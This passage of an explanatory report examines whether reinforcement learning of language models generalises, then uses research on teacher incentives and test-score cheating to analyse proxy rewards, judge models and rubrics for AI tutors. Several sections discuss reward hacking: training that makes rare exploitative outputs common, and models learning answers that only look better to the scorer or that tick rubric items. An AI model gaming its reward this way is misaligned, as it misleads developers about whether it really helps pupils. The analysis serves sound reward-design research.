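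When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, all the scores fell but the order stayed the same. The comparison is still somewhat circular, because the reward model and the judges all estimate which answer people would like, so the chat-trained model had been trained on something close to the test. People may also prefer an answer that doesn't help them most, as when a pupil prefers a tutor who gives the answer away.

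Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, also found that long reasoning learned from checkable problems carries over poorly to tasks such as outlining an essay or planning meals. They then trained models to reason at length before answering ordinary requests, using a reward model to score the answers. This raised scores on three chat benchmarks by 3 to 7 points. Lambert therefore seems right that a chain of thought is useful outside mathematics, but the models needed practice and a reward on non-mathematical tasks to benefit.

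### Working with tools, and larger models

A job also involves using software and reacting to what happens. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each Qwen2.5 model in one of five environments and tested it in the other four. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on household tasks gained 65.44 points on those tasks and an average of 3.13 points in the other environments. Training the same model in a simple grid world instead lowered its online shopping score from 28.59% to 10.25%.

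Transfer within an environment was much better. Training on easy shopping tasks raised the success rate on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Toner asks whether booking flights and scheduling meetings each need their own tasks. These results suggest that small models need practice in each setting, but not at every level of difficulty. Models trained in several environments one after another also kept most of what they had learned earlier.

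All these models are small by current standards, and their training was short. Yin and colleagues' main runs took about three hours each and had 60 rounds, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. Larger models might generalise better, although Hu and colleagues found that the gap between trained and untrained subjects grew with model size.

Developers of larger models report conflicting results. *SWE-RL* (2025) describes a 70-billion-weight Llama model that, after RL only on fixing software issues, scored higher than its earlier version on five other benchmarks, three on code, one on mathematics and one on general knowledge. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a 309-billion-weight model from Xiaomi, claims that RL in about 120,000 coding environments also improved mathematics, general reasoning and other tool use. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), on a 671-billion-weight model, reports that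 RL on only code and search did not improve results on three tool-use benchmarks, whereas RL on a varied set of invented tasks did. The companies started from different models and used different tasks, so both findings could be correct.

Xiaomi trained on more than code. It built separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, search and safety, then taught a single model to match them. For helpfulness and safety, a judge model graded answers against rubrics. In creative writing, no specialist beat the general model, whose score fell from 90.1% to 86.2% when Xiaomi combined the specialists' skills.

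Training on office tasks seems to improve performance on similar office tasks. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the 357-billion-parameter GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional seller of computer parts. Its pass rate on new tasks from the same company rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, and it gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks. The largest gain was on a test of retail customer service, which is similar to the training tasks. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the environment and has an interest in showing that such training generalises.

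Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes Chetan Rane in February as saying that there is proof of some generalisation, "but there are fundamental limitations." Rane runs the agent and RL-environment products at the data company Scale AI, and he has a commercial reason to stress the limitations, because customers need more environments if transfer is limited. He gave no figures for either the generalisation or its limitations. He said RL made up more than half of Scale's training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier.

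## Choosing what to reward: the case of teaching and test scores

If practice on code and mathematics doesn't carry over well to teaching, a developer who wants a better AI tutor has to train it on teaching and choose what to reward. Test scores are the obvious candidate. In *Welcome to The Era of Evals*, Mercor's Foody (2025) predicts that AI systems will eventually learn from real-world signals such as pupils' rising test scores, although he thinks they will always need people to guide them on which styles of teaching work.

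Governments and charities have tied teachers' bonuses, prizes and jobs to pupils' test scores, and economists have studied how teachers responded. Designing a bonus for teachers poses much the same problem as designing a reward for a model. Neither designer can observe learning directly, so both have to use a proxy measure, a quantity scored in place of what they want.

### Five measures of a teacher

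A pupil who has learned to add fractions can still do it three months later, without help, and in a recipe as well as on a worksheet. Good teachers also affect whether pupils turn up, behave and want to carry on with the subject. Each of the usual measures covers part of these outcomes.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | How noisy it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores at the end of a course | Skill on the tested topics | Untested topics, later forgetting, motivation | High for one class in one year |
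| Grades in later courses | Whether the learning lasted and was useful | Pupils who drop the subject | High, because later teachers affect them too |
| Attendance and behaviour | Habits and engagement | Whether pupils learn anything once they are there | High for one teacher, because illness and family matter |
| Pupils' ratings | Clarity, fairness, how pleasant the lessons are | Learning that pupils can't judge for themselves | Lower for a whole class, but the average can be misleading |
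| Observers' scores | What the teacher does in the lesson | What the pupils take away from it | High for a single visit |

A raw test score depends heavily on what pupils knew before the teacher met them, so economists estimate a teacher's "value-added". They predict each pupil's score from earlier scores and background, then credit the teacher with the average difference between the actual and predicted scores. If a class was predicted to average 62 and averages 66, the teacher's value-added that year is 4 points. Some of that difference is luck. *The Intertemporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues, 2009) found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.5 between an elementary school teacher's value-added in one year and the next.

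Value-added is noisy but informative. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) linked school records to tax records for more than a million American children. Pupils who spent a single year with a teacher one standard deviation better on this measure were 0.82 percentage points more likely to attend college at 20 and earned about 1.3% more at 28. The effects are small for one pupil, but a teacher has a whole class every year. Jesse Rothstein has disputed whether the method fully separates good teachers from classes that would have done well anyway. Even so, this is the best evidence that someone who rewards test scores is rewarding something that matters.

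Ranking teachers by their students' grades in later courses can give a different order from ranking them by current exam scores. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students at random to instructors for compulsory courses and gives everyone the same exams. When an instructor's students did unusually well in introductory calculus, they tended to do worse in the more advanced courses that followed. Students of less experienced instructors did better in the introductory course but worse in later ones than students of more experienced instructors. A training run that rewarded calculus exam scores would therefore have favoured the wrong instructors. Because assignment was random, differences between the students each instructor taught are unlikely to explain the result. However, the students were young adults at a military academy,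 so the result may not hold for ten-year-olds learning fractions.

Attendance reflects effects of teaching that tests miss. Jackson (2018), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, examined ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina and combined absences, suspensions, course grades and progress to the next grade into a measure of behaviour. Teachers' effects on behaviour helped predict whether pupils finished high school, beyond what their effects on test scores could predict. Using both measures more than doubled the predictable variation in teachers' effects on such later outcomes. For an AI tutor, the nearest equivalent to attendance is whether pupils come back, which a developer can easily record, but pupils may also come back because the tutor is entertaining or does their homework.

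Pupils can report whether a teacher is clear or unkind, which exams don't measure, but they are worse at judging how much they have learned. At the Air Force Academy, students gave higher ratings to instructors who raised their current grades, but the students of highly rated instructors tended to get worse results later. The reward models used in RLHF are trained on much the same kind of judgement.

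Observers know more about teaching than pupils do, but they see very little of it. In *Gathering Feedback for Teaching*, Kane and Staiger (2012) used trained observers to score videos of lessons. When one observer scored one lesson, lasting differences between teachers accounted for well under half of the variation in scores. Teachers also react to being watched. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied Kenyan primary schools, using visitors' records of teacher attendance. They put less weight on records of whether teachers were in class than on records of whether they were at school, because a teacher who saw a visitor coming could hurry from the staff room to class.

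### When a bonus pulls effort away

A bonus for teaching fractions can lead teachers to put less effort into other lessons, even though it doesn't stop them from teaching those lessons. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows why, with teachers' pay as one of its main examples. In its model, an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with a measured result, and the worker divides effort between several tasks. If work on one task makes work on another more tiring, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one.

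Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours a week on skills that the test covers, such as adding fractions, and t₂ hours on skills that it doesn't, such as explaining why a method works. The teacher's personal cost is:

cost = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂)

The squared terms make each extra hour more tiring than the one before. The product term makes the two tasks compete, and the last term is the satisfaction the teacher gets from teaching. The school pays a bonus b for each hour's worth of tested skill. The teacher adds hours to each task until one more would bring no further gain:

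tested skills: t₁ + ½t₂ − 6 = b

untested skills: t₂ + ½t₁ − 6 = 0

The solution is t₁ = 4 + (4/3)b and t₂ = 4 − (2/3)b. The table shows these hours at four bonus levels, and the value of the teaching to pupils under two assumptions about what the untested skills are worth.

| Bonus | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Value if all hours are worth 1 | Value if untested hours are worth 3 |
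|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

At the largest bonus, the measured result triples and the teacher works 12 hours instead of 8. But if the untested skills matter three times as much as the tested ones, pupils are a quarter worse off than with no bonus. This happens even though nobody cheats and the test measures exactly what it is supposed to measure.

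Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus when one task has a noisy measure and the other has none:

best bonus = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more hour on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes tiring, and C₁₂ describes how much more tiring an hour on one task makes an hour on the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure. In the example, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is ½, so the numerator is B₁ − ½B₂. The best bonus therefore falls to zero once an hour on untested skills is worth twice as much as an hour on tested ones. When the best bonus is above zero, more noise makes it smaller.

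If the teacher cares only about total hours, so that the tasks are perfect substitutes, any bonus for test scores leads the teacher to spend every hour on the tested skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can then be the best contract, even with a worker who doesn't mind risk. But if explaining why a method works makes fractions easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and a bonus for fractions increases both kinds of teaching. Much of the argument over rewarding test scores is about which of these cases is more common.

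A language model doesn't get tired, so the cost function doesn't carry over literally. But a tutoring session has limited time, so drilling likely quiz questions leaves less time for discussion. The good habits a model acquired before RL play the role of a teacher's satisfaction in teaching well. In GRPO, the term that keeps the model close to its earlier version protects those habits to some extent. The equivalent of a fixed wage is training the model to imitate good teachers, without RL.

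### What teachers did when scores counted

In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity in Kenya offered prizes to teachers in 50 schools chosen at random from a group of 100. Glewwe and colleagues compared these schools with the other 50. The prizes, such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary. Schools won them based on either their average score in the government's district exams or their improvement.

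By the second year, scores on the formula that decided the prizes were 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. About two-thirds of this rise came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. The charity had worried that teachers would push weak pupils out, so it gave anyone who missed an exam a very low score, 15 out of 100 in six subjects and 0 in English, which averages 12.9. This removed the incentive to exclude weak pupils, but it also let schools raise their scores by getting more pupils to sit the exams, even if those pupils learned nothing more. Pupils who sat the exams averaged 38, so each additional pupil added about 25 points to the school's total for the average exam. Participation rose by 7 percentage points and the standard deviation was 12.2, so the effect on the formula was 0.07 × (38 −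 12.9)/12.2 = 0.144 standard deviations.

The rest came from the pupils who did sit the exams, whose scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. The charity also gave pupils a separate exam that was unconnected to the prizes and mostly required written answers instead of multiple choice, and the effect on those scores was close to zero. The estimates are imprecise enough that the gap between the two exams could be due to chance, but other results also suggest it is real. Pupils in the prize schools improved more on hard multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank ones. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but headmasters reported more exam-preparation sessions. The gain on the prize formula disappeared the year after the prizes stopped.

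Relying on the teachers' accounts would have made the programme look better. Three-quarters of those interviewed said they had set more homework because of it, but their pupils' reports showed no difference in homework from other schools.

Some teachers go beyond exam practice and cheat. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago who had altered pupils' answers or otherwise cheated on a standardised test. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and stalled the next, and whose answer sheets had odd patterns, such as several pupils giving identical answers to consecutive hard questions. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year.

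Cheating responded to incentives. From 1996, the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it began to hold back pupils who scored below set minimums. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones, which neither policy was likely to affect. Cheating was about 50% more likely in classes whose own teacher administered the exam.

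In 2002, the city let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting over 100 classrooms a few weeks after the regular test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. *Catching Cheating Teachers* reports that the classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year, about twice the city's average of 14.3. On the retest, their gain was only 12.6. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer sheets showed a gain of 20.6 points on the regular test and 21.1 on the retest. So a second test that nobody had prepared for made it possible to distinguish good teachers from cheats, which the original scores did not.

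The statistical search alone would have missed a lot of cheating. When Jacob and Levitt simulated a teacher who corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, their method detected the cheating only 4% of the time, because class scores vary so much from year to year even without cheating.

Daniel Koretz, who studies American school testing, calls a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in learning "score inflation". According to Glewwe and colleagues, he estimated that a Kentucky programme raised scores on the test that determined teachers' rewards by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, but had much smaller effects on a test that didn't. In an earlier study, Koretz and colleagues (1991) studied a school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. Scores fell at once, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got used to the new test. But when the researchers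 gave pupils the old test, the pupils did worse on it than earlier pupils had, which suggests that the recovery largely reflected skill at the test in use.

Incentives don't always have this result. Glewwe and colleagues report a randomised trial in India by Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009), in which paying teachers for higher scores also raised results in subjects that earned no bonus and on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding. Some of those questions were multiple choice, so exam technique may have helped. As in Kenya, exam preparation increased and attendance didn't. Still, the Indian results look more like Holmstrom and Milgrom's case in which the two kinds of teaching support each other, and they are a good reason not to dismiss every rise in a rewarded score.

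### How a valid measure stops working

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued for what became known as Campbell's law, that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was tests, which he thought could be good indicators of achievement under normal teaching but lose that value once scores become the goal. The economist Charles Goodhart had similarly observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a government tries to use it for control. People usually state Goodhart's law in a later wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

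Suppose a class's test score is the sum of what pupils have learned and their technique for this particular test. In a district where nothing depends on the scores, learning varies between 40 and 80 points from class to class and technique adds about 2 points everywhere, so differences in scores almost entirely reflect differences in learning. Then the district starts paying for scores. Every teacher replaces some ordinary lessons with exam practice, which adds 10 points of technique but lowers learning by 5. Every class's score rises by 5 points even though its pupils have learned less.

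The ranking of the classes hasn't changed, however, and scores still correlate perfectly with learning. An article in *Education Next* on Holmström's work makes the same point about a school system where every school spends three weeks on test preparation. Score differences still reflect real differences in achievement, but students have spent three weeks of class time on activities that build few lasting skills.

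Anyone who builds a grader for a tutor model can easily fall into this trap. The natural check is to have experienced teachers rate several hundred lessons and see whether the grader agrees. A high correlation shows that the grader works on lessons of that kind, but not that it will work on the lessons that training produces. If only one lesson in a thousand drills the exact questions on the quiz, the sample will probably include one or none, and the correlation will look fine. But such lessons earn high rewards, so training makes them common. The Kenyan teachers had only two annual exams and still got better at raising the formula score in the second year, while a long training run applies this pressure thousands of times.

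It also explains how Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff can be right about value-added while the results from Kenya and Kentucky are discouraging. Most of the teachers they studied worked when little depended on their value-added, so those who raised scores mostly did it by teaching well. The study shows that scores were a good proxy under those conditions. Chetty and his co-authors warn that teachers might respond to higher stakes by teaching to the test or cheating.

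### An AI tutor with good practice scores

An experiment with AI tutors in a Turkish high school shows how far a convenient measure can diverge from learning, even when no AI is trained to maximize it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions held in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked through practice problems. They then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems, without help.

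The classes differed only in the practice period. One group had only their textbook and notes. A second could also use "GPT Base", a ChatGPT-like interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. A third used "GPT Tutor", which was instructed to give hints instead of answers and had correct solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers. For the two GPT groups, the table adds the effects estimated in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the study's first version, to the textbook group's average scores. The maximum score is 1.

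| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 (+48%) | 0.267 (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 (+127%) | 0.317 (−1%) |

GPT Base lowered students' exam scores, and GPT Tutor made no detectable difference to them. A developer who rewarded practice scores would still conclude that both tutors beat the textbook by a wide margin. Practice scores did rank the two tutors in the right order, so they may be of some use for comparing versions of a tutor, but they can't establish that any version teaches.

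GPT Base's mistakes don't seem to be the main reason. Bastani and colleagues repeatedly sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", and it was right only 51% of the time. Most of its errors were logical, and these lowered practice scores a great deal, but pupils did not do noticeably worse on the exam questions that matched the problems with the most logical errors. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used the chatbot as a crutch and missed the practice. Practice marks counted towards pupils' final grades, so they had a reason to get the answers however they could.

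Pupils with GPT Base did not realize that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, which they hadn't. A reward based on pupils' ratings would have had the same error as the practice scores.

The trial used GPT-4, which is now an old model. The exam came straight after practice, so the trial doesn't show what pupils remembered a month later. The comparison also needed many pupils. Exam scores in the textbook group had a standard deviation of 0.277, so the average for a single class of 20 has a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than the harm the trial detected.

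Other trials have found that pupils can gain on unaided exams. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI tutors, cites a five-month trial in high schools in which a tutor that adapted the order and difficulty of exercises to each pupil led to better results on an unaided final exam than one with a fixed order. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* reports a randomised study of the company's own "study mode". Exam scores in microeconomics were about 15% higher with study mode than without AI, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. OpenAI has an interest in the result, though it did report the neuroscience finding, which did not clearly favour its product.

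### Choosing the measures

These studies suggest testing pupils later, without the tutor, and in a form they haven't practised. For the fractions unit, a quiz at the end of the session might ask for 3/4 + 1/8. Three weeks later, another might ask how much flour a recipe needs, or why 3/4 + 1/8 can't be 4/12 when 3/4 alone is more than that. Pupils whose tutor had only drilled the procedure would do well on the first quiz and less well on the second. The questions also have to change from one group of pupils to the next, or the tutor could drill pupils for the second quiz too.

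Such tests are rarer than they should be. Of the 88 studies of AI tutors that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching in some way, but only 34 measured what learners could do afterwards or how they did on a task. The obstacle is partly practical, since Adak and colleagues note that frequent scores for individual replies are easy to train on but also easy to game, while delayed results reflect learning more closely but are noisier. Training can't wait three weeks for each update, so a workable compromise is to train on a quick measure and occasionally check that it still predicts results on the delayed test.

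Using several measures helps if they fail in different ways. Drilling a class on the questions would have raised both its end-of-session quiz score and its practice score, so adding one to the other gains little. Combining the quiz with a teacher's assessment of the conversation is better, because drilling raises the quiz score and probably lowers the assessment. Somebody still has to set the weights, and the Kenyan formula shows how much can depend on a detail such as the score given to an absent pupil.

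Developers can pursue some goals without including them in the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that employers who can't measure a task well often restrict the worker's other activities instead of paying for more of the right one. Similarly, a developer could cap the share of a session that an AI tutor spends on exam-style questions and leave the rest unscored. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. For a school product, that could mean using intensive reinforcement learning to train one model to mark arithmetic, where the reward is reliable, and training a separate model mostly by imitation to talk to pupils.

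At least one measure should stay out of training, as the charity's separate exam did in Kenya and the retest did in Chicago. For a fractions tutor, it could be pupils' work in the next unit, on ratios, marked by teachers who don't know which tutor each pupil had. If quiz scores rise from one version of the tutor to the next but the ratio work doesn't improve, the developer should stop training on the quiz. The ratio work becomes a less reliable check the more the developer uses it to choose between versions, so a developer who uses it to pick the best of twenty will need a new measure for the next tutor.

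## Grading work that has no single right answer

A developer training a tutor model can't wait three weeks for each update, so they mostly have to grade what the model wrote instead of what the pupil learned. Suppose the task is to comment on a twelve-year-old's essay in favour of a longer lunch break. Eight attempts produce eight different comments, several of them good, and no program can pick out the best. Developers usually use a language model, called a judge model, to grade the comments. Depending on how much freedom they give it, the judge may compare the comment with an expert's, go through a list of criteria, give an overall score, or choose the better of two attempts.

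### Comparing an answer with an expert's

A judge has the least freedom when it decides only whether the model's answer agrees with an expert's. On the worksheet where a pupil wrote 3/4 + 1/8 = 4/12, the expert's diagnosis might be "added the denominators". A program that searches for those words would reject "treats the top and bottom as two separate sums", but a language model can recognise it as the same diagnosis.

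Mathematics has the same problem when answers are more complicated than a number, because an equation can be written in many equivalent forms. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 answers that a rule-based program, math-verify, graded differently from a judge model, OpenAI's o3. Human graders agreed with o3's grade on 94% of them.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used a judge of this kind to train models in a range of subjects. The judge scores how likely an answer is to be right, instead of giving it a 1 or 0. With a judge of 7 billion weights, they trained a model of the same size that beat the ten times larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6%. The larger model is a general-purpose model that didn't have this training, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the judge contributed. The method also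 worked when the reference answers came from web users or other language models instead of experts, which is useful for a developer on a budget.

Reference grading works well for questions with one right answer that can be worded many ways, such as naming a misconception or finding the clause that limits a client's liability. It works poorly for comments on essays. The expert may have commented on the essay's lack of evidence, while the model comments on its muddled second paragraph. Both comments could help the pupil, but a judge that looks for agreement with the expert would fail the model's comment.

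### A weighted rubric

A rubric replaces the expert's answer with a list of things that a good answer should do. The idea comes from education, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A rubric can give separate scores for broad qualities such as clarity, or it can consist entirely of yes-or-no questions, which leave the judge less room for interpretation. For the lunch-break essay, a yes-or-no rubric might look like this:

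| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Points out that the essay gives no evidence for its main claim | 5 |
| Quotes the sentence it is discussing | 3 |
| Suggests one thing to try in the next draft | 2 |
| Fault: rewrites a passage for the pupil | −4 |

The judge answers each question, and a simple formula turns the answers into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weights of criteria met + absolute weights of faults avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

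The absolute weights add up to 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14. A comment that meets the first and third criteria and avoids the fault scores (5 + 2 + 4)/14 = 11/14, or 0.79. If it also rewrites a passage for the pupil, it loses the 4 and scores 7/14, or 0.50. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, get the same effect by wording each criterion about a fault so that avoiding the fault earns the weight, as in "the response avoids misinformation". They point out that a unit test is a special case of this formula with a single criterion.

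Some developers subtract the weights of any faults and divide by the positive weights alone. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses this version for medical questions. Under this version, the two comments would score 7/10 = 0.70 and 3/10 = 0.30, and an empty comment would score 0 instead of 4/14 = 0.29. For this rubric, the original score always equals (10 × the new score + 4)/14. GRPO cancels both the added constant and the multiplication when it subtracts each group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the choice affects training only in variants that skip that division.

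The weights themselves matter much more. A comment that meets all three criteria but rewrites a passage scores 10/14, or 0.71. One that only points out the missing evidence and leaves the writing to the pupil scores 9/14, or 0.64. Training would favour the comment that did some of the pupil's work. If the teacher considers that unacceptable, the developer could raise the penalty weight for rewriting above 5 or set the reward to zero whenever it occurs.

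Rubrics also have to be specific. Gunjal and colleagues found that one fixed list for every question, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than lists written for each question, because it missed what each question required. They also recommend that every item make sense without specialist knowledge. "Identifies the main weakness of the essay" would fail this requirement, since the judge would have to work out what the main weakness is. An item that names the weakness, such as "Points out that the essay gives no evidence", avoids this problem, but somebody has to write a new list for every essay.

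### One overall score, or a choice between two attempts

A judge that gives an overall score, say from 1 to 10, needs no list. The learned scorer in RLHF is a judge of this kind, and it usually gives a number without explanation.

Such scorers are a good reason to think that reasoning models can also improve on tasks without objectively right or wrong answers. Developers have used preference training for years to reward subjective qualities such as helpfulness and style. A developer can have a model reason at length before it answers an ordinary request, score the answer with a preference model, and make the reasoning that led to good answers more likely. DeepSeek-AI did this in the last stage of training R1. On this view, a model can learn to comment on essays through existing training methods if a scorer can distinguish good comments from bad ones.

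One objection is that the model learns to write whatever the scorer rates highly. At first this mostly means writing better comments, but with enough training the model may find comments that only look better. DeepSeek-AI kept its preference-based stage short because of this risk. Defenders of the idea reply that judging work is usually easier than doing it. Someone who has never written fiction can still tell a good story from a bad one, and would probably improve by writing for a year with no feedback but their own judgment. Defenders add that a developer can let the scorer reason before it decides, and keep retraining it on the model's latest attempts.

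The chat experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues support the argument for modest amounts of training. But in teaching, judging the work may not be much easier than doing it. An experienced teacher can quickly see that a comment is clear and kind but still misjudge whether the pupil will act on it.

Overall scores are also crude. A judge may give seven of the eight comments an 8, which gives little information about which of those seven are better. Asking which of two comments is better forces the judge to look for differences. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this on ordinary chat requests, using a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as both writer and judge. The judge scored attempts one at a time or side by side, and each attempt's reward was its average score. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a different judge, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, preferred the trained model's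 answer to a reference model's.

| How the judge graded | AlpacaEval (general requests) | ArenaHard (hard requests) | ArenaHard (creative writing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| One attempt at a time | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Each against one randomly chosen attempt | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Every pair | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Every group of three | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing every pair of attempts beat scoring each one separately in all three columns, though the creative-writing scores have margins of error of one to two points. But it takes 56 judgements for eight attempts instead of 8. Eight attempts make 28 pairs, and the judge has to compare each pair in both orders because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. Comparing the other seven attempts with one chosen at random takes 14 judgements.

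Pairwise grading fits GRPO well, since GRPO uses only the differences within a group. But pairwise grading can't show whether the best of eight comments is any good, so a developer who uses it needs another way to tell whether the model is improving, such as occasionally asking teachers to grade a sample.

### What training against rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues compared several of these graders in the same training set-up. They built two sets of about 20,000 questions, one in medicine and one in science. For each question, OpenAI models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 attempts per question and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge.

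The medical models were tested on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. The best rubric method outperformed a method in which a judge gave one overall score without a rubric, by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are relative. For example, a rise from 20% to 26% would count as a 30% gain.

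The best method showed the judge the rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10, leaving the judge to weigh the criteria. It outperformed the formula with fixed weights, which Gunjal and colleagues found easier to interpret but brittle. Leaving the weighing to the judge partly removes one attraction of rubrics, that anyone can see how much encouragement counts relative to correctness.

A smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues helps show where the gains came from. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

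| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score | 23.9% |
| Overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points to the overall-score method, giving it a rubric written without a reference answer added 8.1, and giving it both added 12.0. Rubrics help, but if an expert has already answered the question, giving the judge that answer provides much of the benefit without a rubric. The lead over imitation is encouraging for anyone who wants a tutor model to do more than copy teachers.

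A gain on HealthBench is harder to interpret than a gain on a programming test because HealthBench is graded by rubric. A model trained to satisfy lists of criteria may have learned to cover every point a list might contain, which raises its score but may not help a parent who asks about a fever. In these experiments, GPT-4o mini also graded both the training and the test, so a model that learned which answers GPT-4o mini scores highly would do well on both. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are at least independent of the ones that OpenAI models wrote for the main experiment.

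The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which avoids most of these problems because its questions have known answers. But the benchmark can't confirm the medical result, because Gunjal and colleagues used it to test different models on a different subject. It also measures whether a model knows science, not whether it explains science well. If a tutor trained on rubrics scored highly on new ones, that would be a reason to run a trial with pupils, but it couldn't replace the trial. Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells training data and has an interest in the method.

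### Training the judge on checkable answers

If the quality of the judge limits the training, a developer can try to train a better judge. Judging can have a right answer even when the original task is hard to check. For example, a developer can give the judge a solution that is known to be wrong and check whether the judge marks it wrong. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a recipe called J1 that turns many kinds of prompt into judging tasks with checkable rewards.

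Aggarwal and colleagues applied J1 to mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B attempted difficult problems 16 times each, and a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled each attempt correct or incorrect. This gave them 18,774 examples, balanced between the two labels, which they used to train a 32-billion-weight judge with RL. The judge wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict, and received a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the label and 0 if not. The trained judge then graded Qwen3-1.7B's attempts at 3,000 problems without seeing any reference answers.

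| Grader | Average on five mathematics contests | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Best learned scorer without reasoning | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B grading itself | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| 32-billion-weight judge, untrained | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| 32-billion-weight judge, trained | 43.4% | 18.8% |

The trained judge did better than math-verify with an answer key, which reached 35.7% on the same problems and 39.6% on easier-to-check ones. So a capable judge without the answers can grade better than a program that has them, at least when the answers are hard to compare. Most of the gain came from using a large judge that reasons, and training it added only 1.5 points.

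The judge had to practise on attempts by the model it would later grade. Judges trained on attempts by a weaker or stronger model led to averages of 41.1% and 40.4%, slightly below the average with the untrained judge, even though they became more accurate on the kind of attempt they practised on. This supports retraining a judge as the model changes. A judge for a tutor model should practise on that tutor's own comments, including its typical mistakes, rather than on a library of comments by human teachers.

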